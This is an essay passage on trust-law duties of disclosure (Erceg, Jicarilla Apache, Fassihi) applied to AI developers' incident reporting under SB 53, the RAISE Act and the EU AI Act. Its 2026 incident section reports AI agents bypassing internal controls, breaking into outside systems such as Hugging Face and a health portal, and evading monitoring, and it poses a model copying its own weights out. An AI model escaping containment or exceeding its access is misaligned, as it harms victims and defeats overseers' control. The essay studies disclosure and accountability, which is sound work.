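Michael Erceg, a New Zealand businessman, set up two trusts in 2002 and 2004 and transferred to them shares in Independent Liquor, a drinks company. He died in 2005. The trustees, Lynette Erceg and Darryl Gregory, sold the shares in 2006, distributed the money and wound up both trusts in December 2010. Michael's brother Ivan belonged to several classes of people who might benefit, but he received nothing from either trust, though he received $95 million under Michael's will. Ivan was bankrupt from February 2010 until May 2014. In September 2014 he sued the trustees for nine kinds of documents. He lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal before the case reached the Supreme Court of New Zealand.

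The trustees argued that Ivan's right to ask for information had passed to the official in charge of his bankruptcy. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he was still a discretionary beneficiary and did not need a property right to make the request. It also held that a judge must decide independently whether the trustees should disclose anything, how much and on what conditions. This rejected the Court of Appeal's view that a court could interfere only if the trustees had made a legal error, considered the wrong things or reached a plainly wrong decision. The judge's discretion is limited, however. A court must order disclosure if a beneficiary with a clear interest needs the deed and accounts to hold the trustee to account, and nothing such as confidentiality counts against it.

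The judges set out ten matters to consider:

1. Which documents the beneficiary wants, taking each class separately where necessary.
2. The context of the request and the beneficiary's purpose. The case for disclosure is compelling if nobody could otherwise check whether the trustee is following the deed.
3. The nature of the beneficiary's interest, including how likely he is to receive something.
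4. Personal or commercial confidentiality, including anything the deed says about it.
5. Practical difficulty or expense in producing the information.
6. Whether the documents reveal the trustees' reasons, which a court would not normally order them to disclose.
7. The likely effect on the trustee and the other beneficiaries, including bad feeling in a family. Refusal may cause bad feeling too.
8. The likely effect on the settlor and outsiders.
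9. Whether redaction or a similar step would protect confidential material.
10. Whether safeguards, such as undertakings or inspection by professional advisers alone, would prevent misuse.

The court also set a starting point, which makes the list less open-ended than it looks. A close beneficiary who asks for the deed and accounts should normally get them. An earlier New Zealand judge had said that only exceptional circumstances could outweigh this, and the Court of Appeal had rejected her view. The Supreme Court largely restored it, though it preferred the term "expectation" of disclosure. This brings back some of the predictability that Dal Pont thought had been lost, at least for basic documents. The expectation weakens as the request gets broader or the beneficiary more remote.

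The judges then sorted Ivan's requests into four categories.

| Category | Documents | The court's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trust deeds, variations and financial statements | The strongest case for disclosure |
| 2 | Trustees' minutes and resolutions | Similar, except that they may reveal reasons |
| 3 | Share dealings and valuations, debts and gifts, bank statements | Obvious commercial confidentiality |
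| 4 | The drinks company's own accounts, registers and minute book | Hardly trust documents, and probably in the company's hands |

Ivan could normally have expected to see the first category of documents from the trust in which he was a primary beneficiary, but the court refused because of how he had behaved. In 2009 he had emailed Lynette threatening to talk to the media and warning of "blood and death" that would stain both trustees. The deeds would show him who else could benefit, and the financial statements would probably show who had been paid. The judges thought there was a real risk that he would harass those people. They also suspected him of looking for grounds to attack distributions to others. As a bankrupt, he could hardly have expected a distribution himself, because most of the money would have gone to his creditors.

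They considered less drastic options. Redacted copies would have left out the information he wanted. If only his lawyers saw the documents, they would have to advise him without telling him what their advice was based on. After refusing disclosure of the first category of documents, the court also refused disclosure of the others. It did the same for the second trust, in which his interest was more remote.

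Michael's wish to keep his brother away from his affairs would not ordinarily have justified withholding the documents. The judges gave little weight to a confidentiality clause in one of the deeds, which allowed disclosure whenever the law required it. Privacy mattered more than usual because Ivan had threatened the trustees. An AI steward that refuses disclosure on grounds of danger would need similar evidence. The trustees had also faced some scrutiny, because the lawyers for Ivan's mother had obtained unredacted copies of the deeds and accounts in an earlier case.

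The judges' handling of the deeds is less satisfactory. They said it was hard to assess Ivan's place among the beneficiaries without seeing the deeds, but decided against him anyway. They could have asked the trustees for sealed copies, as Briggs received in *Breakspear*. Seeing the deeds might not have changed the result, given the threats, but the judges would not have had to estimate the strength of his claim.

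### Since Erceg

New Zealand's Parliament has since put the expectation into law. The Trusts Act 2019, in force since January 2021, presumes that a trustee must give trust information to a beneficiary who asks for it, though this information does not include the trustees' reasons. A trustee may refuse only after weighing a list of factors that overlaps heavily with the court's. The main change is that a trustee who wants to refuse must find grounds for doing so, rather than wait for the beneficiary to prove her need. Ivan Erceg might well have lost under the Act too, because the trustee may still consider confidentiality and the effect on other people.

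Company law has meanwhile moved away from the idea that paying for a document makes it yours. For about 140 years, English law let shareholders who were suing their company read legal advice that it had received. Linklaters explains that the rule was first based on the idea that shareholders owned the assets that had paid for the advice, much as Lord Wrenbury thought beneficiaries owned trust papers. In July 2025 the Privy Council abolished the rule in *Jardine Strategic Limited (Appellant) v Oasis Investments II Master Fund Ltd* (2025), and Erskine Chambers' *Abolition of the shareholder privilege rule* notes that the decision binds courts in England and Wales. Maya does not necessarily lose access to the solicitor's advice in Daniel's file, because he took that advice to run the trust for her and her brother, whereas a company takes advice for itself. A government that acts as trustee may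 argue that its position differs from both.

Trustees who withhold information they owe can also be ordered to pay legal costs themselves. Wilberforce Chambers' *Wilberforce Jersey Conference papers 2026* (2026) reports that one of its barristers won beneficiaries an order for an account and related information in *Dignity Funerals Ltd v Burgess* in November 2025. The High Court made the trustees pay the costs personally and on the indemnity basis, under which any doubt about whether a cost was reasonable is resolved in the winner's favour.

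## Telling beneficiaries about risks and failures without being asked

Trust law obliges a trustee to volunteer some information, because a beneficiary can't ask about something she has no reason to suspect. Maya could ask for the accounts because she knew that the trust existed and that Daniel kept a file. But if a surveyor tells Daniel that the foundations of the house are sinking, a right to information on request won't help Maya until she thinks to ask about them.

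### What a trustee has to volunteer

The main American rule is section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, often with changes. It requires a trustee to keep beneficiaries reasonably informed about how he is running the trust and "of the material facts necessary for them to protect their interests". He owes this duty to the "qualified" beneficiaries, roughly the people who could receive something now and those next in line. The routine part of the duty requires him to tell them within 60 days that he has taken the job, warn them before he changes his fees, and report at least once a year on the trust's property, debts, receipts and payments.

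Section 82 of the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law for judges, focuses more on events. A trustee must tell beneficiaries about significant developments, especially when they need the information to protect themselves. If there are many beneficiaries, the trustee may inform a fairly representative group instead of everyone.

Broadly, a fact is material if it could change what a sensible beneficiary would do. In *Allard v. Pacific National Bank* (1983), a bank acting as trustee sold the trust's only asset, a piece of land in downtown Seattle, without telling the beneficiaries or finding out what other buyers would pay. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the bank should have told them first, because the sale was unusual and affected the whole trust. The bank did not need their consent, but with some warning they could have looked for a better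 offer or gone to court. By the same reasoning, Daniel should tell Maya about the foundations while there is still time to claim on the insurance, but he doesn't need to tell her about a dripping tap.

English courts have not recognised a general duty to volunteer information as broad as the one in section 813, though *Hawkesley v May* (1956) established that trustees must tell a beneficiary who comes of age that he has an interest in the trust.

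### Silence, half-truths and lies

Daniel could mishandle the surveyor's report by saying nothing. He could also write to Maya that the house is fully let and the rent is up to date, which is true but would leave her thinking all was well. Or he could write that the surveyor found no problems.

The last of these is a lie, and the law gives remedies against liars whether or not they are trustees. A half-truth can also be grounds for a remedy. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate said some farms were let to tenants but left out that the tenants had given notice to quit. The description was accurate, but the court let the buyer out of the purchase. Strangers who bargain with each other can usually keep what they know to themselves, but silence becomes a wrong when the silent person had a duty to speak. A trustee has such a duty, so Daniel may be liable for saying nothing where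 a stranger selling the same house might not be.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main federal rule against misleading statements to investors does not cover pure silence, even about something the company was legally required to disclose. Justice Sotomayor distinguished silence from a half-truth by comparing a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

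AI developers are mostly in the position of strangers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most powerful AI models, forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their own published safety rules. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can pursue a company that hides known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards, as CNA explained in September 2026.

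These rules would probably apply to a developer that announced "no customer data was exposed" after its agents had broken into another company's servers, if the announcement misled people about catastrophic risk or the product's safety. They do much less about a developer that announces nothing. They may even encourage silence, since a regulator could later call any sentence in a detailed incident report misleading. A ban on misleading statements works best alongside a duty to disclose certain information. SB 53 contains a few such duties. For example, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new model.

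### Owning up

A beneficiary may most need to know that the trustee has done something wrong, which is what the trustee least wants to reveal. The leading English case on whether a trustee must disclose his own wrongdoing is about a company director. Mr Fassihi was a director of Item Software, which distributed another company's products. While Item was negotiating better terms with this supplier, Fassihi secretly proposed to the supplier that his own company take over the distribution, and he encouraged Item to drive a hard bargain. The talks failed and the supplier ended its agreement with Item.

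In *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that Fassihi, a director of Item, should have told the company what he was doing. Lady Justice Arden based this on a director's basic duty to act in what he honestly believes to be the company's interests, not on a separate duty to confess. She said that Fassihi could not have believed that Item was better off not knowing. Item would have accepted the supplier's terms if it had known about his scheme, so his silence cost it the contract.

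John Armour and Matthew Conaglen objected in *Directorial Disclosure* (2005) that fiduciary duties traditionally forbid conduct, such as taking secret profits or acting with a conflict of interest, rather than require it. An Australian judge refused to follow *Fassihi* on similar grounds in *P & V Industries v Porto* (2006). Another objection is practical, that someone sabotaging his employer is unlikely to report himself because a court says he must.

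The practical objection is weaker than it looks because, as *Fassihi* illustrates, the duty lets the victim recover losses caused by the concealment even if the wrongdoer never confesses. The duty also matters more for an organisation than for one dishonest man. If engineers at an AI company cause an accident, its lawyers and safety staff may have done nothing wrong, and they can cite a duty to report against colleagues who would rather keep quiet. The objection about the nature of fiduciary duties is more serious for directors than for American trustees, who already have a positive duty to inform under section 813.

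The Uniform Trust Code also gives trustees a reason to disclose their own failures. Under section 1005, once a trustee sends a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and the time limit for bringing it, the beneficiary has one year from then to sue. Otherwise the limit is five years, and it starts to run only when the trustee leaves, the beneficiary's interest ends or the trust ends. SB 53 offers developers no similar benefit for reporting an incident promptly.

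### What AI developers must report

No general US law requires AI developers to tell the public when a model behaves dangerously, though some narrower rules apply, depending on what happened and where.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger a suitable authority such as the police |
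| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A similar list of safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one occurred | A state office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | Investors and everyone else, through a public filing |

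California's trigger, the "critical safety incident", is narrower than its name suggests. The first three kinds all require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a summary of the law by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists only the first three.

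Even a report that California receives may never reach the people at risk. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymised and combined information about incidents. SB 53 therefore resembles a trustee's duty to inform a court more than a duty to inform the beneficiaries.

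Europe's rule applies to serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first report, with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues for interpreting the definition according to its purpose, because uncertainty about its scope may be one reason companies report too little. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a site that hosts software packages.

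Securities rules protect investors, who may not care about the same things as the public. A theft of customer records might lower a company's share price without endangering anyone's life, while an unreleased model that is learning to evade its monitors might be dangerous and cost the company nothing that quarter. Anthropic came under these rules when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. But the cybersecurity rule covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so it would not necessarily apply if Anthropic's model broke into someone else's network, although general rules against misleading investors still would.

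### Danger without damage

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model and finds that it has copied its own weights to a server outside the company. Staff delete the copy within an hour, and nobody is hurt. Most people would want at least a regulator to know. In California, the developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the company in the way the fourth trigger describes. Securities rules might not apply either. According to CNA, the main gap in American law is that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if there has been no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.

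California's other requirements fill part of the gap. If the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. If it uses the model only internally, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Either summary could reveal the incident, but the developer carries out the assessments under its own methods and doesn't have to describe a particular near miss in either summary.

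There are decent reasons not to make companies report everything that goes wrong in a test. Testers try to make models misbehave, and if a company had to report each success to the state, it could avoid paperwork by testing less. This is probably why California doesn't require reports of deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Regulators might also struggle to pick out the serious cases from so many reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, warns that there is no agreed method of evaluating "loss of control", so a duty to report it would leave a lot to the company's judgement.

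Trust law requires a trustee to disclose a risk before it causes damage. Daniel has to tell Maya about the problem with the foundations before the house falls down, because she can do more about it then. The same reasoning supports a duty to tell a regulator, in confidence, about unplanned escapes, break-ins and attempts to defeat monitoring, even if they caused no harm. It is harder to decide whether the public should also hear about each one, since attackers would learn from some of the reports.

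The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, moves in this direction. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026. It has the same four kinds of incident as SB 53, but loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights would each count as an incident even if they caused no death or injury (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*).

### Four incidents in 2026

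Several incidents in 2026 show how soon developers tell people what their models have done. A disclosure deadline may run from the event, its discovery, or the company's decision that it was serious, so the table lists these dates separately where possible.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI later in July, with a technical report in August |
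| OpenAI agents enter Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Unconfirmed | Government told on 10 September | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during evaluations | From April | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet. According to Anadolu Agency in July 2026, Anthropic blamed misconfigured evaluations for letting its models reach real organisations. These explanations may well be accurate, but they do not account for how long the companies took to notice that the models had got out, or to tell the people affected.

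Australia's government heard about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it began. OpenAI may have discovered the intrusion late, so the delay doesn't prove that it withheld the news for all that time. Failing to notice its own agents in a national health system for weeks would be closer to Daniel's failure to keep records than to a failure to report what he knew.

California's harm-based triggers probably would not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no recently disclosed incident had caused more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth trigger, which concerns deception, might have applied. The agents got round OpenAI's controls during a cybersecurity evaluation that was presumably not designed to make them deceive OpenAI. An investigator would need to establish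 whether they used deception or simply found a flaw in the controls, and how much the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The Medicare intrusion and Anthropic's breaches fit California's triggers no better. Anthropic's breaches seem the weakest fit for the fourth, because a model that attacks a real company through a badly configured test has not necessarily deceived its developer. New York's list is similar, and its law was not yet in force. Neither state's law would cover Google's test in May unless it caused serious harm or involved a model deceiving its developer.

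European law is harder to apply. Breaking into a health portal could breach laws that protect personal data, but the Act's definition concerns obligations under EU law, and the patients were in Australia. It is also uncertain how far the Act's duties extend to a model not yet on the European market. The Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. As for US securities rules, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a public company that summer. Google's parent company was, but would have had to file a report only if the test threatened its own systems in a way that mattered to investors.

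None of the three AI laws in the table requires the developer to tell the victim. Every American state has a data breach law, but these laws mainly concern the organisation whose data was exposed, so they might require Hugging Face to notify its users without requiring OpenAI to notify anyone. A trustee, by contrast, owes the information to the people whose interests are at stake. The moral case for warning a victim is also simple, because a private warning lets the victim change passwords, close the weakness and check what the agents took, without giving potential attackers any information. Danger to the public might justify delaying a press release, but it would not justify keeping the news from the Australian government.

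### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's proposal for a national disclosure law, which the company had been showing confidentially to congressional offices. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans, issue public reports on new models and report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. They would also have to protect whistleblowers and let outside evaluators examine their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department.

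In exchange, the bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said this would kill most of the flagship AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 and listed its 15-day incident reports among its merits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company helped to pass all three states' laws.

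The public would lose little from a national rule with the same content, but critics argued that the content was worse. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes several of them, including Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. He said the draft was weaker than existing state law in some places, including on reporting deadlines and internal use of models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and better than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information. But he thought it was weaker overall, partly because it gave regulators almost no power to write further rules. That power matters for disclosure because a fixed list of incidents will soon be out of date.

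Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a statement, most of which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the draft was an early translation of the company's June policy framework and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that federal law should displace state law only narrowly, and only in return for a stronger national standard. He said the company would rewrite the clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic called its original wording "not precise enough".

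The promised changes did not clearly include the disclosure laws. Cimino defended common federal standards for public disclosure of testing and for incident reporting, the areas where the draft would override state law, but he said Anthropic was considering stricter requirements for reporting incidents. Anthropic (2026) had already shown a wish for uniformity in the framework, which recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's.

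Cimino had a better answer to the charge that Anthropic had learned nothing from the summer. He said the draft bill requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. If he described it correctly, the draft would have covered the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 probably did not cover. Critics, including thezvi, pointed out that the attack fell far below the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. This is a strong objection to the part of the bill about blocking dangerous models, but a weaker one to the reporting requirement Cimino described.

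Anthropic's position has since changed. On 30 November, Amodei published an essay with five principles for AI legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), companies would have to publicly disclose serious incidents caused by their models, and assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally, and release it. Federal law would set a minimum in many areas, and states could be stricter. This differs considerably from a bill that would have displaced state reporting rules altogether, though the essay proposes principles rather than the wording of a new bill.

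Congress may legislate without waiting for Anthropic's wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to override only less strict state laws. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. Under such a bill, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline even if Congress set a longer one.

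## What is owed when the beneficiary is the whole public

An incident report sent to a state office reaches a handful of officials. A trustee owes information to the beneficiaries themselves, and if a developer holds AI for humanity, the beneficiaries include people who would use the report to repeat the attack. Trust law has little experience of this problem, because it grew up around small groups such as Ruth's grandchildren. The argument against telling everyone goes like this:

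1. Beneficiaries may see what they need to hold a trustee to account.
2. If a steward holds AI for humanity, everyone is a beneficiary.
3. Whatever the steward tells everyone also reaches people who would misuse it.
4. Some of what the public needs would be dangerous in those people's hands.
5. So the steward cannot satisfy the right by informing each beneficiary.

Courts broadly accept that beneficiaries may see the information they need, but the danger of disclosure can outweigh that need. Judges refused Ivan Erceg the trust papers because of his threats, and they could do so without refusing his relatives. A steward that publishes a document can't withhold it from one reader who makes threats, and usually doesn't know who that reader is.

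The claim that everyone is an AI developer's beneficiary is only a moral one, and everyone's interests can count equally even if only some people see the developer's papers. If Ruth's younger grandchild is two years old, for example, she is a beneficiary, but an adult reads the trust's accounts for her.

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it has no mechanism for showing a record to one requester and forbidding him to pass it on. The Supreme Court pointed this out in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), when it refused a man who wanted photographs of a dead White House lawyer. A judge in a trust case can make Maya's accountant promise to keep a valuation private, but nobody can get that promise from eight billion people. A steward can still warn particular victims in confidence, though this does not inform the public.

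Disclosing some information is dangerous, but people tend to treat whole files as dangerous. After the Hugging Face attack, the public needed to know how long OpenAI took to notice, who had approved the exercise and what the company changed afterwards. None of this would help an attacker much. The weakness that the agents exploited is the only information that both the public and an attacker would need.

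The conclusion therefore holds only where the two needs overlap, and even there the public keeps its right. Someone trustworthy can read the dangerous part on the public's behalf, and the steward can disclose the rest to everyone, including that a dangerous part exists.

### The Jicarilla Apache and the government's lawyers

A steward may resist even this by arguing that its own purposes set it apart from an ordinary trustee. The U.S. government won with that argument at the Supreme Court in *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011). The government holds in trust the income from timber, gravel, oil and gas on the tribe's reservation in New Mexico. In 2002 the tribe sued, alleging that officials had invested the money badly. The government handed over thousands of documents but withheld 226. It later agreed to produce 71 of these but continued to withhold the other 155, claiming that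 they were confidential legal advice or lawyers' preparation for litigation.

Communications between a client and a lawyer are normally private. But when a trustee takes legal advice about running the trust, many courts let the beneficiaries see it. The leading American case, *Riggs v. Zimmer* (1976), gave two reasons. First, the beneficiaries are the lawyer's "real clients", since the trustee sought the advice for their benefit and paid for it from the trust. Second, the trustee's duty to inform beneficiaries outweighs his interest in confidentiality. Advice that he buys with his own money to defend himself stays private. Some states, including Texas, reject the exception.

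The trial judge read the 155 documents in private and ordered the government to produce most of the correspondence about managing the fund. An appeals court agreed, but did not decide what would happen if the lawyers had weighed a specific competing interest. The government then produced the documents under an order that barred the tribe from sharing them. The tribe's side therefore already had them when the Supreme Court ruled that the tribe was not entitled to them, though the ruling could still keep them out of the trial.

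Seven justices sided with the government. Justice Alito, writing for five of them, held that neither ground applied. Congress pays the government's lawyers, so the advice cost the tribe nothing. The government also asks for advice as a sovereign carrying out federal law, and may have to consider environmental statutes or its duties to other tribes. Alito refused to sort the documents one by one because officials can't always predict which interests will compete. If they were unsure what would stay private, they would speak less freely to their lawyers.

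Congress had specified what information the tribe should receive, including regular statements and account balances, and Alito held that general trust law could not add to the list. He also gave weight to a regulation that made the documents the property of the United States. This resembles Lord Wrenbury's ownership theory, which the Privy Council had abandoned eight years earlier. Justices Ginsburg and Breyer agreed that the government has distinct interests, but thought the Court should not have gone on to decide how much the government must disclose.

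Justice Sotomayor, the only dissenter, argued that earlier decisions had used ordinary trust law to determine the government's duties once a statute created a trust, and that courts could deal with competing interests case by case. In her view, the government's record of mismanaging tribal money made disclosure more important here than in a private trust. She feared that the decision would further weaken the government's duties to the tribes.

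Hart's law review note, *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2012), sides with Justice Sotomayor's dissent. He points out that the Court had found all the elements of an ordinary trust in an earlier case about tribal timber, and that the statute describes its list of duties as incomplete. He thinks a narrow exception could have accommodated the government's real conflicts. This seems right, because the government had not identified any competing interest in these documents. The majority therefore protected advice about investing the tribe's money because other advice might have been more sensitive.

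An AI developer that wanted to keep its legal advice secret would cite Alito. It would point out that it pays its own lawyers, that no statute makes it a trustee, and that it has shareholders to consider. A court would probably accept this. But the interests Alito protected were public, such as conservation and fairness between tribes. A company's separate interest is mostly profit, and trust law treats a trustee's private interest as a reason for closer scrutiny. Sotomayor's reasoning therefore fits the moral claim better.

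It fits best where a steward has disclaimed other interests, as OpenAI did when it agreed that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety matters. If the directors ask a lawyer whether a release would breach the company's safety commitments, they are asking on the mission's behalf, so the public looks something like the real client. Advice about defending OpenAI against an investigation would stay private on either view. Lawyer-client privilege also protects only communications, not the facts communicated, so even under Alito's reasoning a steward could not use it to justify hiding what its models did.

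### An attorney general for the public

Charitable trusts have for centuries had beneficiaries nobody can list. No particular person can claim the money in a trust to relieve poverty in Leeds, and if everyone in the city could demand the files and sue, the charity might spend its funds on lawyers. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for enforcing such trusts, and American states gave the job to their own attorneys general. Section 110 of the Uniform Trust Code grants a state's attorney general the rights of a "qualified" beneficiary in a charitable trust run from that state. The trustee then has a duty to volunteer material facts to the attorney general, whose office can read a dangerous document without publishing it.

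The arrangement answers the argument about the whole public because the right to information remains, and one official exercises it for everybody. OpenAI's meetings with the California Attorney General's office are a version of this arrangement.

But an attorney general has interests too. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company and supports a school for poor children planned to sell its stake in the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor, and many local voters feared for their jobs. He persuaded a court to halt the sale. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that this left the trust roughly $850 million worse off. Fisher may have sincerely believed he was protecting the public, but the people he protected were Pennsylvania voters, unlike most of the children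 the trust was meant to support.

Humanity's representative would face a larger version of this conflict. California's Attorney General answers to Californians, not to the Australians whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agents entered. His power over OpenAI comes from its charitable assets, so he doesn't have the same power over a developer without a charity, and no state official supervises the federal government as a steward. He also needs people who understand the technical records. The biggest problem is that the public can't tell whether he asked hard questions if his meetings with OpenAI are private. Appointing a representative means fewer people must see the secret, but the public still has to be able to judge the representative.

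### Government as a fiduciary

Alito thought of the sovereign's interests as separate from the tribe's, but Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, start from the idea that a state has no legitimate interests apart from those of the people it serves. On their account, a fiduciary holds discretionary power over the important interests of someone vulnerable to its use. A state fits this description because it makes and enforces law over people who mostly never agreed to it. Its authority depends on using that power for them and on treating them as free and equal persons, none of whom is at another's mercy. Because its beneficiaries disagree, the state can't be loyal to each as a lawyer is to one client, so it owes them all fairness and reasonableness instead.

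On this view, the government's competing interests in *Jicarilla* are the interests of other beneficiaries, such as another tribe or people who depend on a river. Daniel faces the same conflict whenever Maya and her brother want different things, and he still has to tell them how he manages the fund.

The theory permits state secrets. A fiduciary may withhold a weapon's design from people the weapon would kill. But the theory rules out secrets that officials keep for their own comfort, such as a failed test that would embarrass a minister. It also counts heavily against secret rules, because someone who can't find out what rules officials apply to her can't object to those rules and depends on the officials' goodwill.

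In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government*, Davis (2014) doubts that any of this can guide a court. He argues that a private trustee has identifiable beneficiaries and a fairly definite purpose, whereas people dispute what the government is for. Latsonas had the same doubt about OpenAI's duty to humanity. In both cases the doubt is weaker when the obligation is narrow, as disclosure is, because people who disagree about what the government should do with AI can still agree that they need to know roughly what it is doing.

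The theory applies less easily to a company, which can't pass laws or tax anyone. But a developer whose agents can break into a health service has power over people who were never its customers, so part of the argument still applies.

### Secrets the public knows about

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the policy behind it, is incompatible with publicity. A policy fails this test if announcing it would defeat it by provoking everyone's justified resistance. A steward can announce that it withholds instructions for making a pathogen and go on withholding them. But if its policy is to describe embarrassing incidents as dangerous so that nobody asks about them, announcing the policy would defeat it.

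So the test applies to the policy of secrecy, not to the secret itself. Kant also saw that a policy can pass the test and still be unjust, because a ruler strong enough to ignore resistance has no need to hide his plans.

Dennis Thompson develops the idea for elected governments in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens can't hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, yet some policies would fail if everyone knew about them. Thompson considers several ways of easing this conflict, such as disclosing a policy once the danger has passed, or letting the public debate a type of policy in general while hiding the particular case. America's tax agency, for example, admits that it uses a secret formula to help choose which returns to audit, so voters can debate whether it should without cheats learning the formula. Thompson's central requirement is that the decision to keep something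 secret must be open to public debate. Officials have to justify the secret in a process that people can see, not just be able to justify it if asked.

David Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) offers a way to measure how far a secret falls short of this. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding information and can roughly guess what it concerns. It is deep if a small group of insiders also hides that the secret exists. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen places them by how many people know of the secret, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

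Suppose a developer discovers that its unreleased model can design a new nerve agent. If only four executives know, the secret is very deep. It becomes shallower if they tell a regulator, and more so if that regulator has no reason to protect them. If the developer announces that the model failed a chemical-weapons test and says it is withholding the details, the secret is shallow. People can then ask why the developer still runs the model, without learning any of the chemistry.

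In most cases a steward can publish at least the following without publishing the dangerous content:

- that it is withholding something, and what general kind of thing it is;
- the rule it applied, with the harm it fears from disclosure;
- who made the decision, and whether they stood to gain from it;
- who outside the organisation has seen the material;
- when somebody will reconsider the decision.

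This gives the public some of what Maya gets from accounts that omit her brother's medical bills. She can see that there is an entry and take her suspicions to someone with the power to investigate it.

### The case for keeping secrecy secret

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that if the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, it may sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do in public, because others would follow the public example badly. He added that the belief that secrecy can make an action right would itself do harm if it spread, so those who hold it should keep it fairly quiet.

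For an AI steward, the argument might run as follows. A government learns that an AI system has found a weakness in the encryption that protects bank transfers, and that repairs will take three months. If it admits to holding a secret about encryption, depositors may panic and criminals will know where to look. The kindest course may be to say that nothing unusual has happened, and never to admit that the government has a policy of saying so.

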